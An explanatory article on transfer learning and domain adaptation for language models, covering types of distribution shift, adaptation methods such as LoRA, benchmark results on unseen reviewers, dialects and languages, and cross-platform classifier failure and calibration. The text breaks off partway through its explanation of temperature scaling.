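# Transfer learning and domain adaptation: fitting language models to unseen users and new kinds of text

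## What changes when a language model meets new people or new kinds of text?

Transfer learning means taking a model trained on one body of data and using it on another. Most uses of language models depend on it. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, on a huge amount of text, and other people then use it on medical notes, tweets, or one person's emails. The model often does worse on writers and kinds of text that were rare in its training data. Domain adaptation is the part of transfer learning that tries to recover the lost performance.

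In the first round of training, called pretraining, the model predicts the next word of a passage or a word that the developer has masked. After each batch of predictions, a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody has to label the text. Good predictions depend on a passage's topic, grammar and tone, so the model learns to compute numbers that track them, called the text's features. The standard version of BERT, a small model from 2018 that still appears in many studies of this subject, represents a text with 768 features.

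Researchers then fine-tune the model, which means training it more briefly on examples of one task, such as product reviews with their star ratings. They usually test it on a random slice of the same dataset, according to the survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022). Such test data are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same platforms and people as the training examples. A high score on them is a poor guide to performance on out-of-distribution data, which come from somewhere else.

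### Domains, sources and targets

In the star-rating example, let X be the text of a review and Y its stars. A domain is a joint probability distribution P(X,Y), which specifies how often each text occurs with each rating. A platform counts as a domain, and so does a single reviewer, whose distribution covers everything that person might write and the stars they would give. The source is the data a developer used to train or fine-tune the model, and the target is the data people then use it on. For a chat assistant, X would be a user's request and Y the answer that user wants.

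Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, define a domain by the distribution of its texts alone, P(X), and complain that language researchers use the term for almost any collection of texts that share a topic, genre or style. They ask whether Twitter is one domain or several, and leave the question open. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, include the labels as well, P(X,Y), which is more useful when adapting to people. Suppose two reviewers both write "it works fine" about the same kettle, but one gives it four stars and the other gives it three. If they also write alike in general, only the definition that includes labels puts them in different domains.

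Kouw and Loog also distinguish transfer learning from domain adaptation. In transfer learning, anything may differ between source and target, including the kind of input and the set of possible labels. In domain adaptation, the kind of input and the label set stay the same, and only the probabilities change. For example, moving a model from star ratings to spam detection is transfer learning in the wide sense, while moving it from star ratings on one shopping site to star ratings on another is domain adaptation. Ramponi and Plank are stricter, because their definition of a task includes P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the text. Under that definition, the two kettle reviewers set different tasks. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it explains why much of the older work on domain adaptation, which left such cases out of the problem, has little to offer on people who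 judge the same words differently.

Adaptation requires a known target and some data from it. It is supervised if the data includes a few labelled examples and unsupervised if it is only unlabelled text. Domain generalisation is the harder problem of training a model to do well on targets that nobody has seen yet. In a typical set-up from the *WILDS* benchmark, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a model on 245,502 Amazon reviews by 1,252 reviewers and tested it on unseen users, meaning reviewers with no text in the training data. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, distinguish the two problems by what they minimise, which is the error on one fixed domain for adaptation and the expected error on a new domain picked at random for generalisation. A firm that fits a model to one customer's old emails is adapting it, while a firm that ships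 one model to whoever signs up next year needs it to generalise.

### Three kinds of shift

There are two ways to factor the joint distribution:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In each kind of shift, one factor changes while the factor paired with it stays the same. To see how the shifts differ, suppose a platform's reviews use only two phrases, "it works fine" and "really good", and only two ratings, three stars and four, each given half the time. "It works fine" makes up 90% of the three-star reviews and 30% of the four-star ones, so 75% of the people who write it give three stars. A sensible model predicts three stars for that phrase and four for the other, and is right 80% of the time.

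Under covariate shift, the distribution of texts, P(X), changes, but the relationship between texts and labels, P(Y|X), stays the same. On a new site "it works fine" might be far more common, while 75% of those who write it still mean three stars, so the model's rule remains the best one available. But the model may do badly on texts that were rare in the source, because it learned little about them. Kouw and Loog compare this to asking people on a city's main square whether the city is too crowded, where those who live in the centre are over-represented and mostly say yes. The classic remedy weights each source example by P(X) in the target divided by P(X) in the source, so that under-represented texts count for more. This requires the source to contain such texts, and when a handful of examples get enormous weights, the training effectively ignores the rest.

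In a change of label proportions, also known as label shift or prior shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose only 10% of reviews on the new site have three stars, and the wording within each rating is the same as before. Then 9% of all reviews are three-star reviews that read "it works fine", and 27% are four-star reviews that read the same. Three-star reviews' share of those containing the phrase has dropped from 75% to 25%, so the best guess is now four stars, even though no one has changed their standards or way of writing. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists the general result in a table, where P(Y|X) also changes when label proportions change in this way.

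Posterior drift, which many authors call concept shift, occurs when the right label for the same text changes because people or places apply different standards, as with the two kettle reviewers. A change in label proportions also alters P(Y|X), but we can distinguish the two by comparing reviews with the same rating. If the reviewers differed only in how often they give three stars, their three-star reviews would read alike, whereas with different standards, the strict reviewer's three-star reviews read like the generous reviewer's four-star ones.

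Zhu and colleagues cite a sentence from a dataset on attitudes to age: "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life." Of five annotators, two marked it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. A classifier that sees only the sentence must give the same answer for all five. Zhu and colleagues prove that under posterior drift, where the relationship between text and label changes across domains, a model without information about the domain cannot match one that has it.

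### Why real moves mix them

Moving to a new platform usually changes several things at once. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained classifiers on posts labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress, and tested them on Reddit comments and tweets. The training posts averaged 118 words, the Reddit comments 13.5 and the tweets 19. Depression accounted for 56.6% of the training posts and 30.1% of the tweets. The Reddit and Twitter data also had emotion tags, which Pall and Yadav converted into the four categories, so that sadness became depression and anger became stress. They concede that anger does not map cleanly onto clinical stress. Any drop in accuracy between these datasets therefore combines the effects of changes in the texts, the category proportions and the meaning of the labels, and part of it comes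 from how the test was built.

A new population brings a similar mixture of changes. When a filter for abusive comments is moved from one community to another, the dialect changes, the proportion of abusive comments probably does too, and a word that is an insult in one group may be friendly in the other. A single user brings the same mixture. Kouw and Loog mention spam filters, which often start from many people's mail and then adapt to one person. That person has their own vocabulary, receives more or less junk than average, and decides whether a newsletter counts as junk.

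Koh and colleagues reweighted the Amazon training reviews so that every star rating counted equally. Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, meaning that the model did worse on only a tenth of reviewers, fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. They concluded that label imbalance alone does not explain the differences in accuracy between users. That is probably right, but the experiment was crude because it applied the same correction to everyone. A proper test would match each reviewer's own proportions of star ratings.

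Statistical tests can sometimes separate the causes of a drop in accuracy when labels are available for both the original and the new data. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) applies such a test to a classifier of toxic comments on online articles. The test checks whether a given cause lowered accuracy by more than five points in some subgroup containing at least 5% of the data. It found strong evidence for covariate shift (a p-value that rounds to 0.00) and no evidence for a change in how texts map to labels (p = 0.83), though the second result does not show that the mapping stayed the same. The comments in the affected subgroup dealt more with politics, race and identity.

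Some shifts reduce accuracy very little. Koh and colleagues trained a model on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2018. It scored at most 1.1 points lower than a model trained on the later years. They also trained a model on four product categories, including books and electronics, and tested it on others. Its accuracy on pet supplies was 76.8%, compared with 78.8% for a model trained on pet supplies. The gap was much wider for clothing, at 75.2% compared with 83.0%. Almost any two datasets differ in some way, but whether a difference lowers accuracy depends on whether the model's rule relied on what changed.

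### What unlabelled text can reveal

Text from the target is usually easy to get, but labels for it are not, so it matters how much can be learned from the text alone. Enough text gives a precise estimate of P(X), which covers the words the new people use, what they write about, and how long their texts are. But the text alone does not reveal what its labels should be.

In the earlier toy platform example, 60% of reviews read "it works fine". The model is now used on a site where 84% do. If each phrase still goes with the same ratings as before, which is covariate shift, the model is right on 75% of the "it works fine" reviews and 87.5% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 77%, slightly worse than on the original platform. If instead the label proportions have changed, so that 90% of reviews carry three stars, but the wording within each rating has not, the model is right on 90% of the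 three-star reviews and 70% of the four-star ones. Its overall accuracy is then 88%, better than on the original platform. The unlabelled text is exactly the same in both cases, and if posterior drift is also allowed, the accuracy could be anything.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) constructs a similar case from two bell curves and proves the general rule behind it. Without assumptions about the classifier, labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to determine its accuracy on the target only if some assumption about the shift determines P(Y|X) there. The paper's practical method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the model's accuracy on source data, then estimates target accuracy as the share of target examples above the same threshold. On the paper's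 benchmarks, these estimates were at least two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The theorem implies that the method must still fail on some shifts, and the unlabelled text does not show which ones.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) shows that if only the label proportions have changed, the model's own predictions are enough to recover them. In the toy case, the model predicts three stars for 90% of true three-star reviews and for 30% of four-star ones. On the new site it predicts three stars 84% of the time. If q is the share of three-star reviews on the new site, then 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.84, so q is 0.9. The method fails if the model cannot tell two labels apart, and it gives a wrong answer without any warning if people have changed how they write within a rating.

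For posterior drift, no such trick exists in general, because estimating how labels depend on texts requires observing the two together (Kouw and Loog). Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a version of this for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels rather than one. Two targets can agree on all the source data and on an unlimited supply of unlabelled text and still need different cut-offs for which labels go into the set. Labels from the target can resolve the difference, but in their analysis, halving the tolerated error in a cut-off takes about four times as many labels.

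There is one partial workaround, which matters for individual users. Suppose a developer has labelled data from many reviewers, and the terse writers among them tend to rate strictly. A new reviewer's unlabelled texts then hint at that reviewer's standards. Zhu and colleagues treat a person's unlabelled writing as this kind of partial information about the domain. The hint comes from the link between style and standards in the earlier reviewers' labelled data, so it is useful only to the extent that the link holds for the new reviewer.

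### Ways to adapt a model

There are five common ways to fit a pretrained model to a target. The one that changes the model least is in-context learning, which adds text to the prompt and leaves all the weights unchanged. For example, a user can paste in ten of a reviewer's old reviews with their star ratings, add a new review, and ask the model to predict its rating. The effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

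In linear probing, the developer freezes the pretrained model and trains only a linear output layer on the features it produces for each text. With BERT's 768 features and five possible star ratings, that layer has 3,845 parameters, compared with 110 million in the frozen model. If the features do not already separate a grudging "fine" from a contented one, the new layer cannot separate them either.

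LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reaches into the model itself. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which turns an incoming list of numbers x into W0x. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave W0 frozen and train a small addition to it, so that the layer computes with

W0 + BA

in place of W0. If W0 has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The number r, the rank, is small. A squeezes the input down to r numbers and B spreads them out again to d. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model.

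The full matrix W0 has d × k entries, while B and A together have r × (d + k). *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this second count, along with a typical width of 4096 and a rank of 8. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, W0 has about 16.8 million entries and B and A have 65,536, so the developer trains about 0.4% as many numbers. After training, the developer can add BA into W0, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

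Hu and colleagues shrank the file for each adapted version of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The original model and a hundred of these files take up about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would take up 35 terabytes. Files this small make it practical to store a separate adapter for each person. However, BA can change each matrix in only r independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adaptation seldom needs more, and their results support this for ordinary tasks. On eight tests of English understanding, a LoRA version of the model RoBERTa averaged 87.2 and a fully fine-tuned one averaged 86.4. Most of those tests use the same kind of text as their training sets, so they don't show how the two methods compare on new domains.

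Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights using labelled examples. It is the most flexible way to fit a model to a task, but it can also distort features that are useful for text unlike the fine-tuning data.

Continued pretraining also usually updates every weight, but it takes place before any fine-tuning for the task. The developer trains the general model further on next-word or masked-word prediction, using unlabelled text from the target domain, then fine-tunes it on labelled source data. Because this method needs no target labels, it is an obvious candidate for new users. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested it on the Amazon data in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, using unlabelled reviews by the people in the test set. Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 53.9% with the extra training and 54.2% without it, a difference well within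 the noise.

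## How much worse do models do on people they were not trained on?

On Amazon reviews, DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, was about three percentage points less accurate for new reviewers than for reviewers in its training data. Accuracy varied much more from one reviewer to another, even among those in the training data. Koh and colleagues ran this test in 2020 on Amazon-WILDS, the review dataset in the *WILDS* benchmark. The scores are dated, but the design is still useful because it separates the effect of a reviewer being new from that of a reviewer being hard to predict.

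### Amazon reviewers

Koh and colleagues assigned reviewers at random to training or testing, so the two groups should not differ systematically. They fine-tuned the model to predict the star ratings of 1,252 reviewers and tested it on 75 reviews from each of 1,334 others. For comparison, they also held back 75 reviews from each of 626 people in the training set.

Average accuracy was 74.7% for reviewers in the training set and 71.9% for unseen reviewers, a gap of 2.8 points. For the reviewer at the 10th percentile, accuracy was 57.3% in the training set and 53.8% among unseen reviewers, a gap of 3.5 points. But even in the training set, the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 17.4 points below the average.

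Some of that spread is luck, because 75 reviews give only a rough estimate of how well the model does on each person. Koh and colleagues calculated that if every unseen reviewer were equally easy to predict, the one at the 10th percentile would still score 65.4%. So chance accounts for at most 6.5 of the 18.1 points between the average unseen reviewer and the one at the 10th percentile. The remaining 11.6 points reflect real differences between people and are more than three times the drop caused by unfamiliarity.

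Accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. Random guessing among five ratings would be right 20% of the time, so the model was probably wrong in some consistent way about the reviewer with the lowest accuracy. That person may have used the stars differently from most people. Other low scores may arise because, as Koh and colleagues point out, some people write reviews that reveal little about their ratings, and no model could predict those ratings well from the text. The researchers could not work out how much of the spread is unavoidable because they had too few reviews per person to train a model on the difficult reviewers alone. The dataset includes only people with at least 150 reviews, so the results may not hold for occasional customers.

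In a similar test on Yelp, the model did no worse on new people. Koh and colleagues trained it on about a million reviews by 11,856 people and tested it on 1,600 others. Accuracy at the 10th percentile was 56.0% for both seen and unseen reviewers. Chance alone would have put that figure at 60.1%, so accuracy did differ between people, though less than on Amazon. The Yelp training set had over nine times as many reviewers as the Amazon one, which may explain why the model did as well on new people. But it also had four times as many reviews, and the model was the full-sized BERT, so the cause is uncertain.

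### Attempts to help the worst-served reviewers

Koh and colleagues tried three training methods on the Amazon data that use the identity of each training reviewer:

- CORAL penalises the model when the means and covariances of its features differ from one reviewer to another.
- IRM, or invariant risk minimisation, penalises features that would need a different linear output layer for each reviewer.
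- Group DRO, or distributionally robust optimisation, concentrates training on the group with the highest error.

Group DRO, CORAL and IRM did not beat plain fine-tuning, which pools everyone's reviews and minimises the average error. Accuracy at the 10th percentile was 53.8% for plain fine-tuning, 53.3% for group DRO, 52.9% for CORAL and 52.4% for IRM. With 75 reviews per person, one review changes a person's accuracy by 1.3 points, so these differences amount to about one review. The three methods also had lower average accuracy than plain fine-tuning, by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

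One likely reason is that all three methods produce a single rule for everyone, which cannot suit reviewers with different standards. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues did slightly better, raising the 10th percentile from 55.1% to 56.4% by giving a newer model 20 of each reviewer's other reviews.

Unlabelled text did not help either. Besides continued pretraining, Sagawa and colleagues tried three other ways of using 268,761 unlabelled reviews from the test reviewers, about 200 per person. All three scored lower at the 10th percentile than plain fine-tuning, which scored 54.2%. CORAL, which aligns the features of training and test reviewers, and DANN, which learns features that a second classifier cannot use to tell the two groups apart, both scored 53.3%. Pseudo-labelling, in which the model predicts the missing ratings and then trains on its predictions, scored 52.3%.

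Sagawa and colleagues then trained the model on the true ratings of the same extra reviews, about 200 from each person in the test set. These people were no longer new to the model, and its scores came close to those that Koh and colleagues had found for familiar reviewers. Average accuracy rose from 72.0% to 73.6%. Accuracy at the 10th percentile rose by only 2.2 points, to 56.4%, with everyone sharing one model. This suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main problem.

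Another option is to train several models and average their predictions. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) found that this helped on most of the image tasks they took from *WILDS* but made no difference to accuracy on Amazon reviews. They suspect that the models were too alike, because all of them started from the same pretrained weights. A method that learns a range of plausible values for each weight in the output layer, instead of one value, was more accurate than plain fine-tuning on the Amazon data. However, its calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) was worse, because it was more overconfident.

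### Groups mentioned in online comments

CivilComments-WILDS, another dataset in the benchmark, contains 448,000 online comments labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. It groups comments by the identities they mention, regardless of who wrote them. Every group appears in the training data, though some appear rarely. The dataset therefore tests whether a model does as well on small groups as on large ones, rather than how well it does on unseen people.

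Koh and colleagues measured accuracy separately for the toxic and the harmless comments that mention each identity, which makes 16 groups. Their model was right on 92.2% of all comments but only 56.0% of those in its worst group. It did badly on toxic comments in general, because they were a minority of the training data. When Koh and colleagues reweighted the training data so that toxic and harmless comments counted equally, accuracy for the worst group rose to 69.2% but overall accuracy fell to 89.8%.

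Reweighting helped on the comments but not on the Amazon reviews. This is probably because the worst groups of comments all had too few toxic examples, while Amazon reviewers differ from the average in many ways.

Reweighting also left large differences between the groups. Group DRO, applied to the two labels, gave nearly the same result for the worst group, at 69.1%. The resulting models correctly labeled as non-toxic 92.6% of harmless comments that mention Christians, but only 76.0% of those that mention LGBTQ people and 72.2% of those that mention Black people. Koh and colleagues then treated comments that mention Black people as separate groups during training. The best result for the worst group was 70.0%, a difference within the noise, and accuracy fell for some other groups.

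Adding about 1.5 million unlabelled comments of the same kind barely raised the score on the worst group. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, the best method using these comments scored 66.9%, compared with 66.6% for reweighting alone. With true labels for the extra comments, the score was 69.4%. Part of the remaining gap may come from the labels. Koh and colleagues suggest that annotators may disagree more often about comments that mention certain identities, which would lower even a very good model's score on them.

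### Dialects and large language models

Models much larger than DistilBERT, trained on far more text, are more accurate for everyone, but the gap between dialects remains. The clearest recent evidence is in Yang (2026). *The Dialect Tax* gave eight models the same reasoning questions in Standard American English and in African American English, with about 300 questions each on algorithms, logic, maths and planning. The right answer does not depend on the dialect, so this is close to a pure case of covariate shift.

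The table gives the results when the models reasoned step by step. The last column, calculated from the two accuracies, is the percentage increase in errors when the question is in African American English.

| Model | Standard American English | African American English | Gap in points | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 | 34% |
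| Qwen 3, larger version | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 57% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion weights | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 | 8% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 17% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 | 13% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 | 5% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 | 12% |

Every model did worse on African American English, including when Yang asked for an answer without any reasoning. The gap was smaller in the larger Gemma and Llama models, about the same in the two GPT models, and almost three times as wide in the larger Qwen model. With this many questions, a difference of a point or two could be noise, so the pattern within any one family is weak evidence. But the gap shows no sign of disappearing as models grow, and it becomes larger relative to the errors that remain. GPT-5.5 makes about a third more mistakes for someone who writes in African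 American English, while the small Llama model makes 13% more.

Step-by-step reasoning did not close the gap between the dialects either. It raised GPT-5.5's score on the standard questions from 63.3% to 91.1%, but the gap only shrank from 3.7 points to 3.1. The newer models that have replaced GPT-5.5 may do better.

One possible cause is the way a model splits text into tokens, the fragments of words that it processes. A spelling such as "buildin" may become several tokens, while "building" is only one, and African American English takes slightly more tokens per word on average. To test this, Yang made nine smaller models process every question one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened in five of them and narrowed in four, so splitting words into tokens is not the main cause, at least when the model is in use.

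Yang also compared how different texts would change a model's weights during training. Two versions of the same question, one in each dialect, pushed the weights in less similar directions than two unrelated texts in Standard American English did. This suggests that what a model learns from standard text carries over only partly to the same content in another dialect, but it does not prove that the partial carryover causes the wrong answers.

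Some other measurements of dialect gaps are harder to interpret. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports lower accuracy for every non-standard variety of English on three sets of questions. Its main comparison keeps only the questions that a model answered correctly in Standard American English, so the standard score is 100% by construction and the dialect score cannot be higher. A model that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions would appear to fall from 100% to 50%, even if dialect had no effect. Yang's comparison does not have this problem, so it is a better guide to the size of the gap.

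In *DialectLLM* (2026), larger models were better at recognising and producing dialects, but performance levelled off among the largest. When asked to name the dialect of a conversation, every model with fewer than 8 billion weights did worse than always answering "British". Even the largest models were biased towards dialects with plenty of text. Anthropic has not published the sizes of its Claude models, so the analysis relies on guesses about them, and the exact relationship between size and performance is uncertain.

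Most of these tests use rewritten or artificial text, and real speakers may be harder or easier for a model to understand. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) used 100 excerpts from real conversations. It tested GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on detecting five grammatical features of the dialect and on writing the next turn of the conversation. Models that could detect the features did not reliably use them in their replies. But the study did not measure whether speakers of the dialect get less accurate answers, which is what Yang's figures are about.

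The evidence also covers a narrow range of dialects. *DiaLLM* (2026) reports that research has concentrated on African American English and on speakers who switch between languages, with much less attention to Australian, Indian and northern British English. Yang's test varies only the wording of a question, so it has no result for individual people comparable to the one for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. A three-point gap between two dialects could hide much larger differences between individual speakers.

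### Languages and local knowledge

Scale has done more for people who write in other languages, though the results are mixed. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collected over 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages from 86 countries and paired each with an English translation. Some questions, such as those on mathematics, have the same answer everywhere. If a model gets one of these right in English but wrong in the original language, the language probably caused the error.

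On these questions, nearly all the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did better in English. Romanou and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate overall, but they found no reliable evidence that the gap between English and the original language narrows with size. In some model families, though, the average gap was smaller in larger models. In Gemma 3, it was 9.2 points at 4 billion weights, 6.2 at 12 billion and 4.0 at 27 billion, and in Llama 3.1 it fell from 16.3 points at 8 billion to 10.1 at 70 billion. Apertus, a Swiss open model, had a gap of 9.2 points at both 8 and 70 billion.

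The strongest commercial models no longer had this gap. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% in the original languages and 76.0% in English, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81.1% and 75.5%. Translation errors may explain part of the difference, because GPT-5.5 produced the English versions and people did not check all of them. The scores are also averages over 91 languages, so some languages could still have a large gap.

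The accuracy gap between widely known and local facts has not narrowed. Romanou and colleagues compared questions about well-documented facts, such as major historical events, with questions about things recorded mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and regional cooking. Accuracy on the local facts was 14.5 points lower for commercial models and 14.4 points lower for open-weight models. These gaps are approximate because GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into the categories, and human annotators agreed with it 76% of the time.

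On 13.6% of the questions about particular regions, the 23 models as a group did no better than chance in either English or the original language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such questions. The models probably lack the facts needed to answer these questions, so better command of the language would not be enough.

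## What breaks when a classifier moves to another platform, and what repairs it?

A classifier that moves to another platform may sort posts badly, and it may be far too confident in its answers. Pall and Yadav measured both failures in the mental-health classifiers described earlier. They fine-tuned four small models on 35,556 posts from a collection on Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. They tested the models on 7,620 other posts from that collection, 6,257 Reddit comments and 2,883 tweets. The models did well on the Kaggle posts and badly on the Reddit comments and tweets. The overconfidence was easy to fix, but better sorting required labelled posts from the target platform.

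### How far performance fell

Pall and Yadav measured sorting with AUC (area under the curve). For depression, AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen depression post a higher depression score than a randomly chosen post from another category. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. They averaged AUC over the four categories.

For calibration they used expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into ten bins by the model's stated confidence and compares that confidence with how often the model is right:

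ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. If a model's confidence is 95% for a bin of posts and 45% of its predictions for them are correct, that bin has a gap of 0.5.

The table gives the range for three of the models. It leaves out the fourth, GoEmotions-RoBERTa, because its developers had already fine-tuned it on the corpus that supplied the Reddit comments.

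| Test posts | AUC | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.983–0.987 | 92.8–93.6% | 0.056–0.060 |
| Reddit | 0.637–0.685 | 75.4–76.8% | 0.208–0.229 |
| Twitter | 0.596–0.611 | 40.9–46.0% | 0.506–0.542 |

BERT classified 46% of the tweets correctly, with a calibration error of 0.506. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 97%. Accuracy on Reddit looks respectable only because "normal" was the largest category. The share of depression posts that BERT and RoBERTa detected was 83 percentage points lower there than on Kaggle.

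A classifier can be poorly calibrated on a new platform and still sort comments fairly well. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) reports a test of a toxicity classifier on 7,599 comments from another platform, labelled for hate speech. The classifier's AUC was a decent 0.81, but its calibration error was 0.29.

### Is the platform to blame?

Pall and Yadav attribute the failure to differences between the platforms, and they have a point about length. Their models read at most 64 tokens of each post, which truncated 59% of the Kaggle posts and none of the Reddit comments. A model trained on the openings of long personal accounts may have learned little that applies to a 13-word reply. But the Kaggle posts came from several social-media platforms, so the classifier did not simply move from one platform to another.

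The difference in category shares between Kaggle and Twitter cannot explain much of the drop. AUC compares posts in a category with posts outside it, so the shares affect it only by changing the mix of posts outside. On Kaggle, the three models had an AUC of about 0.97 for stress. If the wording within each category had stayed the same, Twitter's mix of categories could have lowered that to about 0.94 at worst, but the AUCs on Twitter were between 0.52 and 0.54.

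The labels are a more serious problem, because they came from emotion tags. To test whether the mapping from emotions to conditions mattered, Pall and Yadav regrouped the categories in several ways, including a split between normal and everything else. With that split, AUC still fell by 27% to 35% on Reddit and by 35% to 39% on Twitter. They concluded that the mapping was not the cause, but that does not follow. Merging categories removes confusion between anxiety and stress, but every version of the test still treats an emotion tag as the truth about someone's mental health, so a comment by somebody annoyed about a late bus counts as a sign of a condition. Pall and Yadav accept that only clinical labels for the Reddit and Twitter posts could settle the matter.

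GoEmotions-RoBERTa, which is not in the table, had already trained on the corpus behind the Reddit test, so the style of Reddit comments was not new to it. It still scored only 0.703 on that test. After further training on 625 of the Reddit comments with their new labels, it scored 0.925, the best result of the four. This suggests that it mostly needed to learn which emotions now counted as which condition. Alternatively, training on Kaggle posts may have overwritten some of what it had learned, and the 625 comments restored it.

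*The Divergence Hypothesis* (Hassan, 2026) came closer to separating the effect of the platform from the effect of the labels. People labelled a set of Reddit posts and a set of tweets for signs of stress. A second set of tweets, from the same collection as the first, was labelled automatically: a tweet counted as stressed if its author had reported a mental-health diagnosis. Hassan compared a simple classifier based on 154 features of writing style with MentalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on mental-health text, and with LLaMA-3, a larger general model given three examples in its prompt.

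The scores below are macro F1, which averages F1 over the categories. F1 combines the share of the classifier's flags that are correct with the share of posts deserving a flag that get one.

| Classifier | Reddit, human labels | Twitter, human labels | Twitter, automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 0.739 | 0.701 | 0.504 |
| MentalBERT | 0.801 | 0.715 | 0.418 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.613 | 0.800 | 0.522 |

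With human labels, the style classifier lost 4 points and MentalBERT lost 9 when moved from Reddit to Twitter, while LLaMA-3 gained 19. On Twitter, switching from human to automatic labels lowered all three scores by 20 to 30 points. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of tweets contain different posts. Many automatic labels are also wrong, since people with a diagnosis write plenty of tweets that show no stress. Hassan thinks the change of platform alone is unlikely to explain the results, but says that proof would require a controlled experiment with both kinds of label on the same platform.

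The opposite experiment keeps the label definition and changes the platform. A 2018 competition asked entrants to sort English and Hindi posts into overtly aggressive, covertly aggressive and non-aggressive. Entrants had about 15,000 Facebook posts in each language to develop their systems, and the Twitter tests had about 1,200 posts each, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Text Representation Schemes on Multilingual Social Web* (2019). In *RiTUAL-UH at TRAC 2018 Shared Task*, Safi Samghabadi, Mave and colleagues (2018) reported English F1 scores of 0.592 on Facebook and 0.566 on other social media, a difference that could be noise in tests of this size. In Hindi the score fell from 0.629 to 0.485, which is too large a drop to be chance. Their systems relied largely on word-level features, so the size of the drop may not carry over to pretrained models.

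Ren, Zhao and Wang (2026) found a much wider spread for a pretrained model in *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining*. They fine-tuned a Chinese RoBERTa on COLD, a collection of comments from Zhihu and Weibo. Annotators then labelled 500 comments from each of four platforms using the same scheme. The F1 score for offensive comments was 0.79 on COLD's own test set. On the newly labelled comments, it was 0.56 for Zhihu, 0.55 for Tieba, 0.43 for Weibo and 0.22 for Xiaohongshu.

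All four platforms shared one labelling scheme, so a change of definition cannot explain the differences between them. The kind of insult probably explains some of those differences. On Xiaohongshu, 86% of the offensive comments relied on irony, metaphor or similar disguises, compared with about half on Weibo and Tieba. The drop from COLD is harder to interpret because COLD had its own labelling rules. The score nearly halved even on Weibo, which had supplied some of the training comments. When Ren and colleagues checked 192 disagreements between the model and the annotators, they attributed 59% to model errors and the rest to borderline comments or labelling mistakes.

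Performance can also fall without any change of platform. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) trained BERT on one of two collections of tweets labelled for hate speech and tested it on the other. AUC was 0.70 whichever collection it was trained on, not far above what Pall and Yadav found on Reddit. The HatEval collection covers hate against women and immigrants. In the Davidson collection, 70% of the tweets that counted as hateful were ones that most annotators had called merely offensive.

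A change in what the labels mean probably accounts for much of the drop that Pall and Yadav measured, although the Chinese and Hindi results show that the platform matters too.

### Correcting overconfidence

The cheapest repair is temperature scaling, which makes a model less confident without retraining it. A classifier computes a raw score for each category, then turns these scores, z, into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a constant T:

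p = softmax(z / T)

Suppose a model scores one of four categories 8 and the other three 0. Its confidence in the first is 99.9%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of T = 8 changes them to 1 and 0, and its confidence drops to 48%.

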